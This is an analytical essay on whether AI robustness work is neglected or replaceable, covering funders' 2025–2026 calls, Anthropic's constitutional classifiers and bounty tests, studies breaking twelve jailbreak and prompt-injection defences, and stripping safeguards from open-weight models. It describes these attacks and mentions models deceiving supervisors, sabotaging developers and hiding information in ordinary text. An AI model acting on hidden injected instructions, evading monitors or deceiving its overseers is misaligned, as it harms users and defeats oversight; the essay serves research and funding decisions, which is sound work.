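Critch's argument that companies will pay for robustness applies to chatbots too, since no company wants its product in the news for giving bomb-making instructions. A commenter on O'Gara's post added that serious harm from misuse would be a huge threat to an AI company's commercial success. O'Gara was less confident, because companies seemed to tolerate people being able to make their models misbehave, and he expected some to argue that gun manufacturers are not liable for murders either.

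Both views can be right, because the commercial incentive depends on who bears the harm. If a chatbot insults its users, the company bears most of the harm, but if somebody uses it to start an epidemic, nearly all the harm falls on people who may never have heard of the product. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

A hypothetical company is worth $20 billion. Embarrassing outputs cost it $30 million a year in lost customers and cost everyone else $10 million. There is also a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses its model to cause $500 billion of damage. The expected harm from misuse is $500 million a year, but the company's owners can lose only $20 billion, so their expected loss is $20 million a year. For each problem, the company could buy a safeguard that halves the risk.

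| | Embarrassing outputs | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone, per year | $40 million | $500 million |
| Part that falls on the company | $30 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the safeguard, per year | $10 million | $50 million |
| Saving to the company | $15 million | $10 million |
| Saving to everyone | $20 million | $250 million |

The company buys the first safeguard because it costs $10 million and saves the company $15 million. It turns down the second, which costs $50 million and would save the company $10 million, even though the world as a whole would be $200 million better off with it.

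In this example, a researcher who joins the company to reduce embarrassing outputs is easy to replace, because the company would have paid someone to do that work anyway. A researcher who finds a way to provide the second safeguard for $8 million a year changes what the company does, because buying it is now in the company's own interest. Reducing the price to $45 million wouldn't change the company's decision by itself, but it might make it easier for a government to require the safeguard. This gives a safety-minded researcher a reason to work on making safeguards cheaper, including by reducing what FAR.AI called the robustness tax.

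The gap between private and public benefit narrows as companies grow. A company worth more than $100 billion would buy the second safeguard at the original price if a catastrophe would destroy the whole company. But the company might survive if investigators couldn't trace the attack to a particular model or if courts put most of the blame on the attacker.

The two kinds of safeguard also overlap. Training a model to resist jailbreaks that people share online will stop some dangerous uses as well as embarrassing ones, and the company has strong commercial reasons to do it. It has the least commercial reason to defend against a patient attacker who finds an unusual method and tells nobody, because customers never see the failure. Work on that kind of attack therefore seems more likely to be neglected than work on widely discussed jailbreaks.

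### Models that anyone can download

These safeguards all assume that the company controls the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing and run it with no monitor. O'Gara accepted this, and his case explicitly assumed that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones for the next few years. Redwood Research also wrote that its proposal would not help at all with open models.

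Open models reduce the value of safeguards on closed models but don't eliminate it. Suppose open models match the abilities of the best closed ones after nine months. A safeguard on a closed model then protects people for nine months, which gives governments and hospitals time to prepare, and the next closed model creates a new gap. If the safeguard prevents harm worth b a year, it is worth 0.75b for each generation of models. An applicant should value the work less if they expect the gap to close, and more if they expect developers to stop openly releasing the most dangerous models.

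Some researchers have tried to build open models that resist retraining. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why robustness research on language models is making so little progress, explains that defending against retraining is even harder than stopping jailbreaks because the attacker can change the model as well as the input. Other researchers have already broken many of the proposed defences.

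Open models also make closed ones easier to attack. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that people could learn to attack a very large closed model by studying smaller, freely available ones.

### From pixels to text

Several of the people who exposed weaknesses in language models had previously worked on images. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Fredrikson had found vulnerabilities in image classifiers in 2020, and his team used similar methods on chatbots. Carlini had spent years breaking image defences, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had worked on adversarial examples in the physical world.

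Their most useful skill was probably testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Image researchers had often tried to detect adversarial examples with a separate program, and Zou and colleagues wrote that these detectors had "universally failed", because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. Anyone designing a monitor for a chatbot would want to know about this failure, although a company that can ban its users has an advantage the image researchers did not consider.

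It was less clear how well the defences carried over. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests three ideas from the image literature: detecting strange inputs, rewording inputs before the model reads them, and adversarial training. Automated attacks on text were weak and needed a lot of computation, which made the usual adaptive tests harder to carry out. The paper therefore leaves open whether filters work better for text than for images, or whether attackers just needed better tools.

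Carlini described the same difficulty in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. He also said text might be easier to defend because there are far fewer possible inputs, but researchers might not be able to tell when they had succeeded.

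Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers, for two reasons. A wrong label is a clear failure, but people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now often use another language model to judge answers, and a defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Image researchers could also rely on automated attacks to find the worst case, whereas people still found better attacks on language models than programs did.

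This weakens the claim that image researchers had a comparative advantage in the new work. Their mathematical tools became much less useful, and an inventive person with no training in machine learning might be better at finding jailbreaks. But comparative advantage depends on what people give up. A researcher who would otherwise have developed one more defence against small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures gave up very little by switching, so the move could make sense even if only half of her skills were useful.

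Thousands of other people had the same background and the same reason to switch. As a group, image researchers may have been better suited to the work than most machine learning researchers, but this did not make any one of them hard to replace with another. Only the few who could reliably show that a defence failed had a strong case for being hard to replace. Carlini, the clearest example, later moved to Anthropic. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* lists him as a mentor at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where his topics include red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and deception by AI systems. His career shows how far the skills can take an exceptional researcher, but it is much weaker evidence about an average doctoral student.

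In the talk, Carlini said that more than 9,000 papers had brought very limited progress on image classifiers, and he urged alignment researchers to choose problems that would not require them to solve adversarial examples first. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described jailbreaks as far from solved. Anyone who moved from images to text therefore risked working for another decade on a problem that was important and relatively neglected but hardly tractable. A narrower question, such as whether a given monitor can catch a given kind of attacker at a price a company will pay, was more likely to have an answer.

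## 2025 and 2026: what safety funders ask robustness researchers to do

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research. This was nearly seven times the total of its earlier university grants for robustness, though it covered all of technical safety. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars on the eight it was especially eager to fund and daggers on three where it would hold proposals to a high bar. The other ten are unmarked. Open Philanthropy asked applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

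Four of the eight stars are in a group of five areas called adversarial machine learning, the part of the list closest to robustness, even though FAR.AI had called the robustness field relatively crowded two years earlier. The conditions attached to each area required projects to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them, which excluded much of what robustness researchers usually do, including most work on images.

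| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted | What it excluded or ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Star | Inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal | Mistakes, misunderstandings and invented facts |
| Control evaluations | Star | Tests of whether monitoring would stop AI systems that tried to sabotage their developers | Settings that ordinary security measures would make safe |
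| Backdoors | Star | Models built to misbehave on certain inputs, and ways to catch them | Attackers who can only tamper with training labels |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Star | New ways to improve the worst behaviour of a single model | Filters and monitors around the model |
| Robust unlearning | None | Removing knowledge so thoroughly that an attacker with the weights cannot recover it | Methods that pass only weaker tests |
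| Activation monitoring | None | Detecting harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity | Detectors with no strong rival method to compare them with |

### What the stars cover

The starred area on jailbreaks is narrower than its name suggests. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, asks for cases in which a model takes actions that serve some forbidden goal, preferably as an agent carrying out a task over many steps. Tricking a chatbot into one bad answer is usually not enough. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to disappear over time as developers made their models more capable. The guide does not call this a counterfactual argument, but it is one, because it implies that people with other motives will fix these failures anyway. Critch had made much the same argument in 2020 about robustness to distribution shift, but Open Philanthropy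 applied it to only one kind of failure and left the rest of the subject open to proposals.

Open Philanthropy also cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about inputs from someone who asks for help with a crime, and described this as being more interested in safety than in security. For example, an applicant could study situations in which models seem to deceive their supervisors without being told to. The star therefore only modestly supports O'Gara's case for robustness, which rested on human attackers. Open Philanthropy said jailbreaks were worth studying because they show how well developers can instil rules in a model, which will matter more as people give models more to do.

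The funder objected that adversarial training of language models generalises poorly to new attacks and makes the models less capable. One alternative it liked was latent adversarial training, which it had already funded through a grant for Stephen Casper's project. This method perturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, so researchers do not have to find every jailbreak, a task that may become infeasible.

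In this method, researchers keep the changed activations within a fixed distance of ones they have already observed. But inputs that cause rare and terrible behaviour may produce activations far outside that limit, and some changes within it may match no real input. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the fixed distance with a limit based on how the model's activations actually vary. Image researchers would recognise the problem with a fixed distance, and those who have spent years thinking about distance norms would have useful background for this project.

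Open Philanthropy excluded filters and monitors from this area because it thought it risky to rely heavily on monitors that attackers, or the models themselves, might learn to evade. Redwood Research had suggested nearly the opposite in 2023, that companies could manage misuse with weak models and good monitoring. The two disagree only in part, since Open Philanthropy hoped to fund some work on monitors under the heading of control evaluations. But those evaluations concern AI systems that have to complete an act of sabotage before anyone catches them, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged makes the defender's job much easier than preventing jailbreaks.

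Unlearning means removing information from a trained model, such as virology that would help a person build a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy required a strict test of whether the information is gone. For example, a developer removes 1,000 facts, and an attacker who has the model's weights retrains it on 800 of them. If the model can then answer questions about the other 200, the method never removed them. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. A method that passed would help even after someone stole the weights, when a filter is useless.

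Open Philanthropy did not say why this area has no star, though it has the clearest link to catastrophic misuse of any area in the group. It may have thought the problem too hard, or less relevant to its main worry. It was especially interested in the possibility that AI systems develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that focus fits its choice of starred areas better than neglectedness does.

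### Where neglect comes in

The guide discusses neglect, but doesn't give it as a reason for starring the robustness areas. Open Philanthropy wrote that most research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful had neglected encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in ordinary-looking text. In another area, it wanted researchers to go beyond what companies already had an incentive to do. For jailbreaks and adversarial training, its reasons were that the problem is important and current methods fail. We can infer that the reviewers thought robustness researchers had left important gaps, since they ruled out so much of the usual work, but they did not base this judgment on how many people were in the field.

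Neglected areas did not always get a good mark either. Open Philanthropy wrote that people had put little effort into aligning superintelligent AI relative to the importance of the problem, yet it put a dagger on entirely new approaches. Such work had made no clear progress, and the reviewers feared they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. They said something similar about the other two areas with daggers. They also warned that the whole list was biased towards areas they knew and was not an objective ranking.

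A dagger therefore reflects judgements about both the work and the reviewers, without showing how much weight each had. If an area makes no progress whoever works on it, a newcomer should probably stay away. If few funders can assess the proposals, good projects may go unfunded, and someone with another source of funding might do a lot of good.

### How a star changes an applicant's choice

Most applicants cannot write a credible proposal in all 21 areas, and a star next to agents would not give a specialist in unlearning the expertise to work on them. The stars mainly influence people who could do either of two projects and have little preference between them.

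Suppose a researcher could study either how agents respond to jailbreaks, which is a starred topic, or robust unlearning, which is not. She thinks the unlearning project is worth 100 units and the jailbreak project 80. She puts her chance of funding at 20% for unlearning and 30% for jailbreaks. Without a grant, she would do nothing of comparable value. These numbers are invented.

| | Jailbreak project (star) | Unlearning project (no mark) |
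|---|---|---|
| Value if funded | 80 | 100 |
| Chance of funding | 30% | 20% |
| Expected gain if her grant displaces nobody | 24 | 20 |
| Expected gain if her grant displaces a project worth 75 | 1.5 | 5 |

If the funder supports every proposal above a certain standard, she should choose the starred jailbreak project, because a 30% chance of 80 is worth more than a 20% chance of 100. If a dagger meant that her chance on a project was only 5%, she should avoid it unless it was worth at least 480, six times as much as the jailbreak project.

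The order reverses if the funder has a fixed number of grants, because funding her project then displaces the lowest-ranked project that would otherwise have been funded. If that project is worth 75, her jailbreak study adds only 5 units when it wins, while the unlearning study adds 25. The loss is smaller if the displaced project gets funded elsewhere. In a round with a fixed budget, she has more reason to propose work she thinks is unusually valuable, even if the funder is less keen on it.

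The 2025 call seems closer to the first case. Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough, and it described the call partly as an experiment to gauge demand. After the April deadline, it set a higher bar for late applications because its staff had mostly moved on to other stages of the process. Staff time may therefore have been scarcer than money, in which case one applicant could still crowd out another by taking up a reviewer's time.

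Some of the grants could also make later researchers less likely to displace one another. Besides funding single projects, Open Philanthropy offered money to start university laboratories and organisations, usually between $50,000 and $5 million. A new laboratory creates places for students and staff, including people who narrowly missed out on a post elsewhere.

### What followed the 2025 call

There seems to be no public list of the grants that resulted from the call, so outsiders cannot check whether the starred areas got most of the money. The technical safety team at the renamed organisation, Coefficient Giving, made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises training in grantmaking with the organisation. That figure includes grants made outside the call, and MATS does not break it down by subject.

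According to the same advertisement, trainees write assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, and approach potential grantees about important neglected work. Neglectedness may therefore have influenced the team's decisions on robustness, even though the public guide doesn't mention it there.

FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI considered only people whom trusted experts had nominated, because it had little capacity to evaluate applications. If reviewers are that scarce, someone who knows robustness well might be harder to replace as a grantmaker than as an applicant.

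Coefficient Giving does not appear to have issued another general call for technical safety research. In July 2026 its website still had the 2025 text, marked as closed. Its calls since then have been in neighbouring subjects, with one on AI governance due in January 2026 and another on biosecurity that closed in May. In the biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons. A summary of the call, *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, lists technical safeguards for AI and biotechnology among the eligible projects. A researcher concerned mainly with human attackers may now have a better chance with the biosecurity team than the 2025 guide would suggest, since that guide preferred work on accidental failures.

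### Other funders draw the line elsewhere

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is stricter about jailbreaks. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it excludes finding jailbreaks unless the project contributes to the fundamental science of robustness. It also excludes model safeguards, including input and output filters and constitutional classifiers (filters trained from a written set of rules). The programme offered grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

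Much of what remains is robustness research in a broad sense. Schmidt Sciences asked why models that behave well in tests go wrong under distribution shift or pressure, how to estimate the chance of rare failures, and which kinds of training continue to work against attackers. It said it was asking because current methods often change only a model's surface behaviour. It gave no reason for excluding safeguards. It also excluded near-term product engineering, so it may see filters as engineering, which companies can do themselves. Or it might simply have wanted a programme with a clear scientific focus.

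The UK government's AI Security Institute made safeguards one of four priority areas for its £5 million Challenge Fund, alongside control, alignment and societal resilience (Research Connect, *AISI Challenge Fund*). The fund was announced in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the official notice, the money was for gaps and challenges in these areas (Contracts Finder, 2025).

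The AI Security Institute also told applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition, known as additionality, is the clearest statement of counterfactual reasoning by any of these funders. Under this rule, the laboratory in the earlier example of crowding out should apply only for the one project that the government agency would not have funded.

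The rule is hard to enforce because the institute cannot observe what the laboratory would have done without the grant, and the laboratory has an obvious reason to say nobody else would pay for its projects. Still, asking the question might discourage a well-funded group from applying for work it has already begun. It also favors people with few other sources of money, such as a junior researcher with an unusual idea.

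The institute has a separate, larger programme on alignment, worth £15 million. According to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, applicants had to study how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. As in Open Philanthropy's call, the main concern was misaligned AI, but a robustness researcher could contribute to the first problem by building monitors that are hard to fool.

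The developers have paid for some outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs it. The forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects include a FAR.AI study of the "safety-adversary gap" in language models, Faculty AI's automated attacks to look for biological risks, and Apollo Research's monitors for agents that might scheme against their developers.

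The Frontier Model Forum's reasons for the fund include supporting independent, standardised evaluations of models' capabilities and safety. The forum doesn't mention crowding, but one more employee at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot provide that independence. It plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which suggests that it wants to avoid general additions to a large literature.

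| Funder | Robustness work it asks for or has funded | Main stated reason | Crowding or additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Competent violations; alternatives to adversarial training | Current methods do not make models follow rules reliably | Mentions neglect in other areas, but not as a reason for the robustness stars |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science of robustness; no filters or isolated jailbreaks | Current training often changes only surface behaviour | Not mentioned |
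| AI Security Institute (Challenge Fund) | Safeguards and control | Gaps in its priority areas | Requires research that would not otherwise happen |
| Frontier Model Forum | Red-teaming, monitors, studies of attackers | Independent evaluation and urgent bottlenecks | Not mentioned |

Schmidt Sciences would therefore turn down a proposal to build a better input filter for chatbots. Open Philanthropy would also turn it down under its research area on alternatives to adversarial training, while the AI Security Institute would consider it if nobody else would pay. The applicant can infer little from these decisions about whether filters are worth building. A funder can leave a subject out because another funder covers it, and Schmidt Sciences has itself contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which supports work on monitors.

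Competition also differs between schemes. The AI Safety Fund accepted about one proposal in ten. In another of its programmes, the AI Security Institute received over 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20, or less than 7%. When so few proposals are funded, the best rejected projects are probably nearly as good as the weakest funded ones, so an average winner mostly displaces a similar applicant. The many rejections also suggest that much possible work goes unfunded, and that more money, or a researcher who brings her own, could increase the total amount of research.

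American government agencies may soon add funding. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, reports that the US military's research agency and the National Science Foundation are setting up a university forum for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with projects of $750,000 to $3 million. Griffin wrote this for a commercial grants site in June 2026, when the agencies were still asking universities for information. If the money arrives on that scale, philanthropists who fund the same laboratories will have more reason to worry about crowding out.

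### What Anthropic would like outsiders to do

A funder may pay for research that no developer ever uses. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in January 2025, starts with what developers would find useful and describes research that outsiders could do now to help make future systems safe. The list offers no money or support. Members of the company's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important.

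Anthropic acknowledged that "substantial research" on robustness already existed but thought that some areas were underexplored, including how to measure jailbreaks. Most tests count how often a model fails to refuse. Anthropic also wanted to know whether the answers would really help someone cause harm, and how likely people with different resources would be to find the attack themselves.

The other was adaptive defence. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed it in 2021, and Anthropic still called it less explored more than three years later. Such a defence might become more cautious with an account after several suspicious requests.

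Anthropic also encouraged work on unlearning and suspected there was ample room for progress. It wanted models that behave almost exactly as if they had never seen the dangerous material, even after someone tries to retrain them. Open Philanthropy had not starred this area, so a researcher who considered only starred areas would miss a problem that a leading developer wanted outsiders to solve.

The list also helps in judging replaceability. Anthropic wrote that it would like to see progress in many of the directions but lacked the capacity to invest in them. Its own staff are unlikely to do that work anyway, so an outsider who does it contributes more. But the company did not say which directions it meant, and it was already doing research in some of the areas. A developer also has less reason to recommend research that would mainly expose it to stricter rules, so the list is better evidence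 of what Anthropic could use than of what the public most needs.

Anyone can read the list, and if 50 research groups build realistic jailbreak benchmarks because of it, the fifty-first will add little. By October 2026 the list was 21 months old, so a researcher who wants to act on it should first look at what others have published since. They could also ask Anthropic whether it still lacks the people to do the work.

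## 2025 and 2026: who already builds and tests safeguards

In January 2025, Anthropic published its list of problems for outsiders, and its own safeguards researchers released a new kind of filter for Claude. A year later they had a version that cost a small fraction as much to run. Someone who joins such a team is joining work that is already well under way.

### Filters trained from written rules

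*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for the user's question and one for the model's answer. To train them, developers first write a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many questions and answers of both kinds, and the developers translate them, reword them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. The filters learn from these examples to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

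After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes, the answer filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed, correct answers and cannot check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use.

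Anthropic tested the filters in three ways. In one test, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, 183 of them actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype over two months. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

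The second test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts on a more practical version of the filters, which cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which was too small a difference to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its filters. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, and then four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration favoured attackers, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and the company left the filters unchanged all week. With real customers, it could investigate accounts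 that repeatedly set off the filters and fix any weakness it found.

Anthropic had its own reason to fund the filters. Under its policy at the time, it could release more dangerous models only if its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it said it was developing better defences to deploy more capable models safely. This resembles Critch's description of a company that waits to reach a threshold before releasing a model, and so releases it sooner when robustness improves. It also suggests that Anthropic would have funded the filters whether or not one more safety-minded person had applied to work on them.

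### The same protection for less

Anthropic also built the second version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that each filter in the first version checked only part of the conversation, which testers had learned to exploit. A single filter that judged the answer together with the question was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

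To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. Because Claude has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It checks every conversation and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger filter. For those conversations, the decision depends on a weighted average:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score**

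Training the probe was awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations, while the probe has to judge them part of the way through. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating those openings correctly. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set it off. They then weighted each position in the text by how strongly the probe suspected harm there:

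**weight at position t = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions**

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, and τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Suppose the score is −2 at one position in a harmless opening and 3 at one position in the harmful part. With τ at 1, their weights are in the ratio 0.14 to 20.1, so the opening position gets less than 1% of the two positions' combined weight and hardly affects the training.

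Testers attacked each design in turn. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, separate filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
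| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the earlier filters still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final design would add about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but they measured only 0.073% for the earlier version themselves, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

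The evidence on robustness is weaker still. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. But if the final design were only as robust as the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. Even at the earlier version's higher rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat the discoveries as independent, and the questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

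In the earlier example, a researcher could persuade a company to buy a safeguard by making it cheap enough. Anthropic's existing staff have already done this. A newcomer who halved the remaining overhead would save less than half a percentage point.

Much of this work is demanding engineering that people who have never worked on AI safety can do well, which also bears on replaceability. The second paper has 29 authors, all of whom worked at Anthropic. Fifteen contributed to infrastructure or monitoring, while two attacked the filters. In the first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a software error that let users see some text after the filter had flagged it. The first paper has more than 40 authors, including Catherine Olsson, who in 2018 had advised engineers on entering the field.

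### Twelve more broken defences

Defences from the wider research literature fared much worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

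The designers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Two of the defences were meant to keep the model focused on its user's request. Only about 1% of the attacks on a standard list got past them, but more than 95% succeeded once Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defences. The team also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues considered the testing of such defences worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

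These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence could withstand an attacker with plenty of computing power, while Anthropic measured how much work an attack takes. A filter that a skilled person can get past in 30 hours fails by the first standard, but it may still stop most amateurs.

The pattern is much the same as in 2018, when Carlini and two colleagues broke most of the defences from a leading conference. It suggests that another defence tested on the usual list of attacks is worth very little, and that people who can test defences properly are still scarce. But nine of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so these companies were paying for at least some of this testing, including tests of other people's defences.

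### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

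Davies also reported that getting requests for help with biological misuse past the safeguards took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This counts against the argument that companies have the least commercial reason to prevent catastrophic misuse. Some developers have evidently put their best protection against biological misuse, perhaps because of their own policies or for fear of regulation. The institute also found that protection varies between models, so the argument may still hold for companies that have done less.

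In Davies's data, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed the gains in robustness to investment in engineering. If he is right, somebody has to do that engineering for each new model. But Davies called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and with what tools.

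The value of the work has probably risen since 2023, when O'Gara thought chatbots might be no more help with biological weapons than a search engine. The institute has since found that, compared with novices who had only the internet, novices with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, though such a protocol is still far from a weapon.

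In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human effort a less reliable measure of safety. In June, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models. By then somebody had found what the company called a potential narrow jailbreak, and the US government responded by ordering a halt to all access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

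An order like that makes the company bear much more of the harm from a weak safeguard. If a company can lose its foreign customers over a single narrow jailbreak, its managers have a strong reason to hire robustness researchers themselves, and each recruit becomes easier to replace.

### How many people do this

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of research agendas, has the closest thing to a headcount for safeguards. It estimates that more than 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) work on classifiers, monitors and similar defences that operate around a model while it is in use.

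Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in the survey and used only public information. It also left misuse out of the survey, although many of these safeguards are meant to prevent misuse. It separately estimated that more than 500 people adjust models' behaviour through training, which presumably includes much of the work on refusals. A reader found that a language model had apparently invented the titles of three outputs listed under an unrelated heading, so individual entries need checking.

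Headcounts for all of technical AI safety are less useful. A count of staff at 68 active organisations gives about 620 full-time equivalents in 2025, but it assigns each organisation to a single category. Anthropic's 40 people all count as interpretability researchers, although 29 people there wrote the second paper on filters. Adversarial robustness is grouped with several other subjects in a miscellaneous category. The total also misses many academics who work on safety at institutions that do not call themselves safety organisations.

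The largest group missing from both counts is company staff who never publish. Arb Research lists a Robustness team among OpenAI's safety teams but doesn't give its size. Neither count shows how many people at these companies investigate suspicious accounts or keep the filters running. If 400 people work on safeguards instead of 100, one more person is worth a quarter as much under the 1/N rule. But even 400 is far fewer than the number of researchers implied by the thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

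### Where few people work

Few people seem to test safeguards independently. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations for attacking versions of their filters: the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI. Bounty hunters add many hours of testing, but the company chooses their questions and sets their rewards. Attacks in general are common, and Arb Research lists 57 outputs from people who attacked current models or deliberately induced bad behaviour in them. Sustained testing of a deployed safeguard is harder to arrange because it usually needs the developer's cooperation and people who understand the dangerous subject well enough to judge the answers.

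The lack of comparable tests makes the shortage worse. Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure for evaluating the 12 defences and warned that their success rates were not comparable. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Scoring is part of the difficulty. Researchers have often counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer began with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help with that". According to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, this no longer works because OpenAI now trains models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. A request about explosives might produce a list of licensed professionals and a safety lecture. For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI therefore checks whether the model really complied, whether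 the answer serves the attacker's goal, and how many points it covers on a list written for that goal. If 60 of 100 answers begin agreeably but only 15 contain anything useful to an attacker, the old method gives a failure rate of 60% and the stricter one gives 15%.

A good common test could help more than another defence, because customers and regulators could use it to see which companies are lagging, and one group can supply it for everyone. FAR.AI already has a leaderboard, so a second one would have to measure something different to be worth much.

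Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have the weakest protection. Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted around 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had altered specifically to remove their safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model roughly ten times more resistant to this kind of tampering, but Casper reported that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of retraining. The UK AI Security Institute found that an attacker can undo existing methods in minutes.

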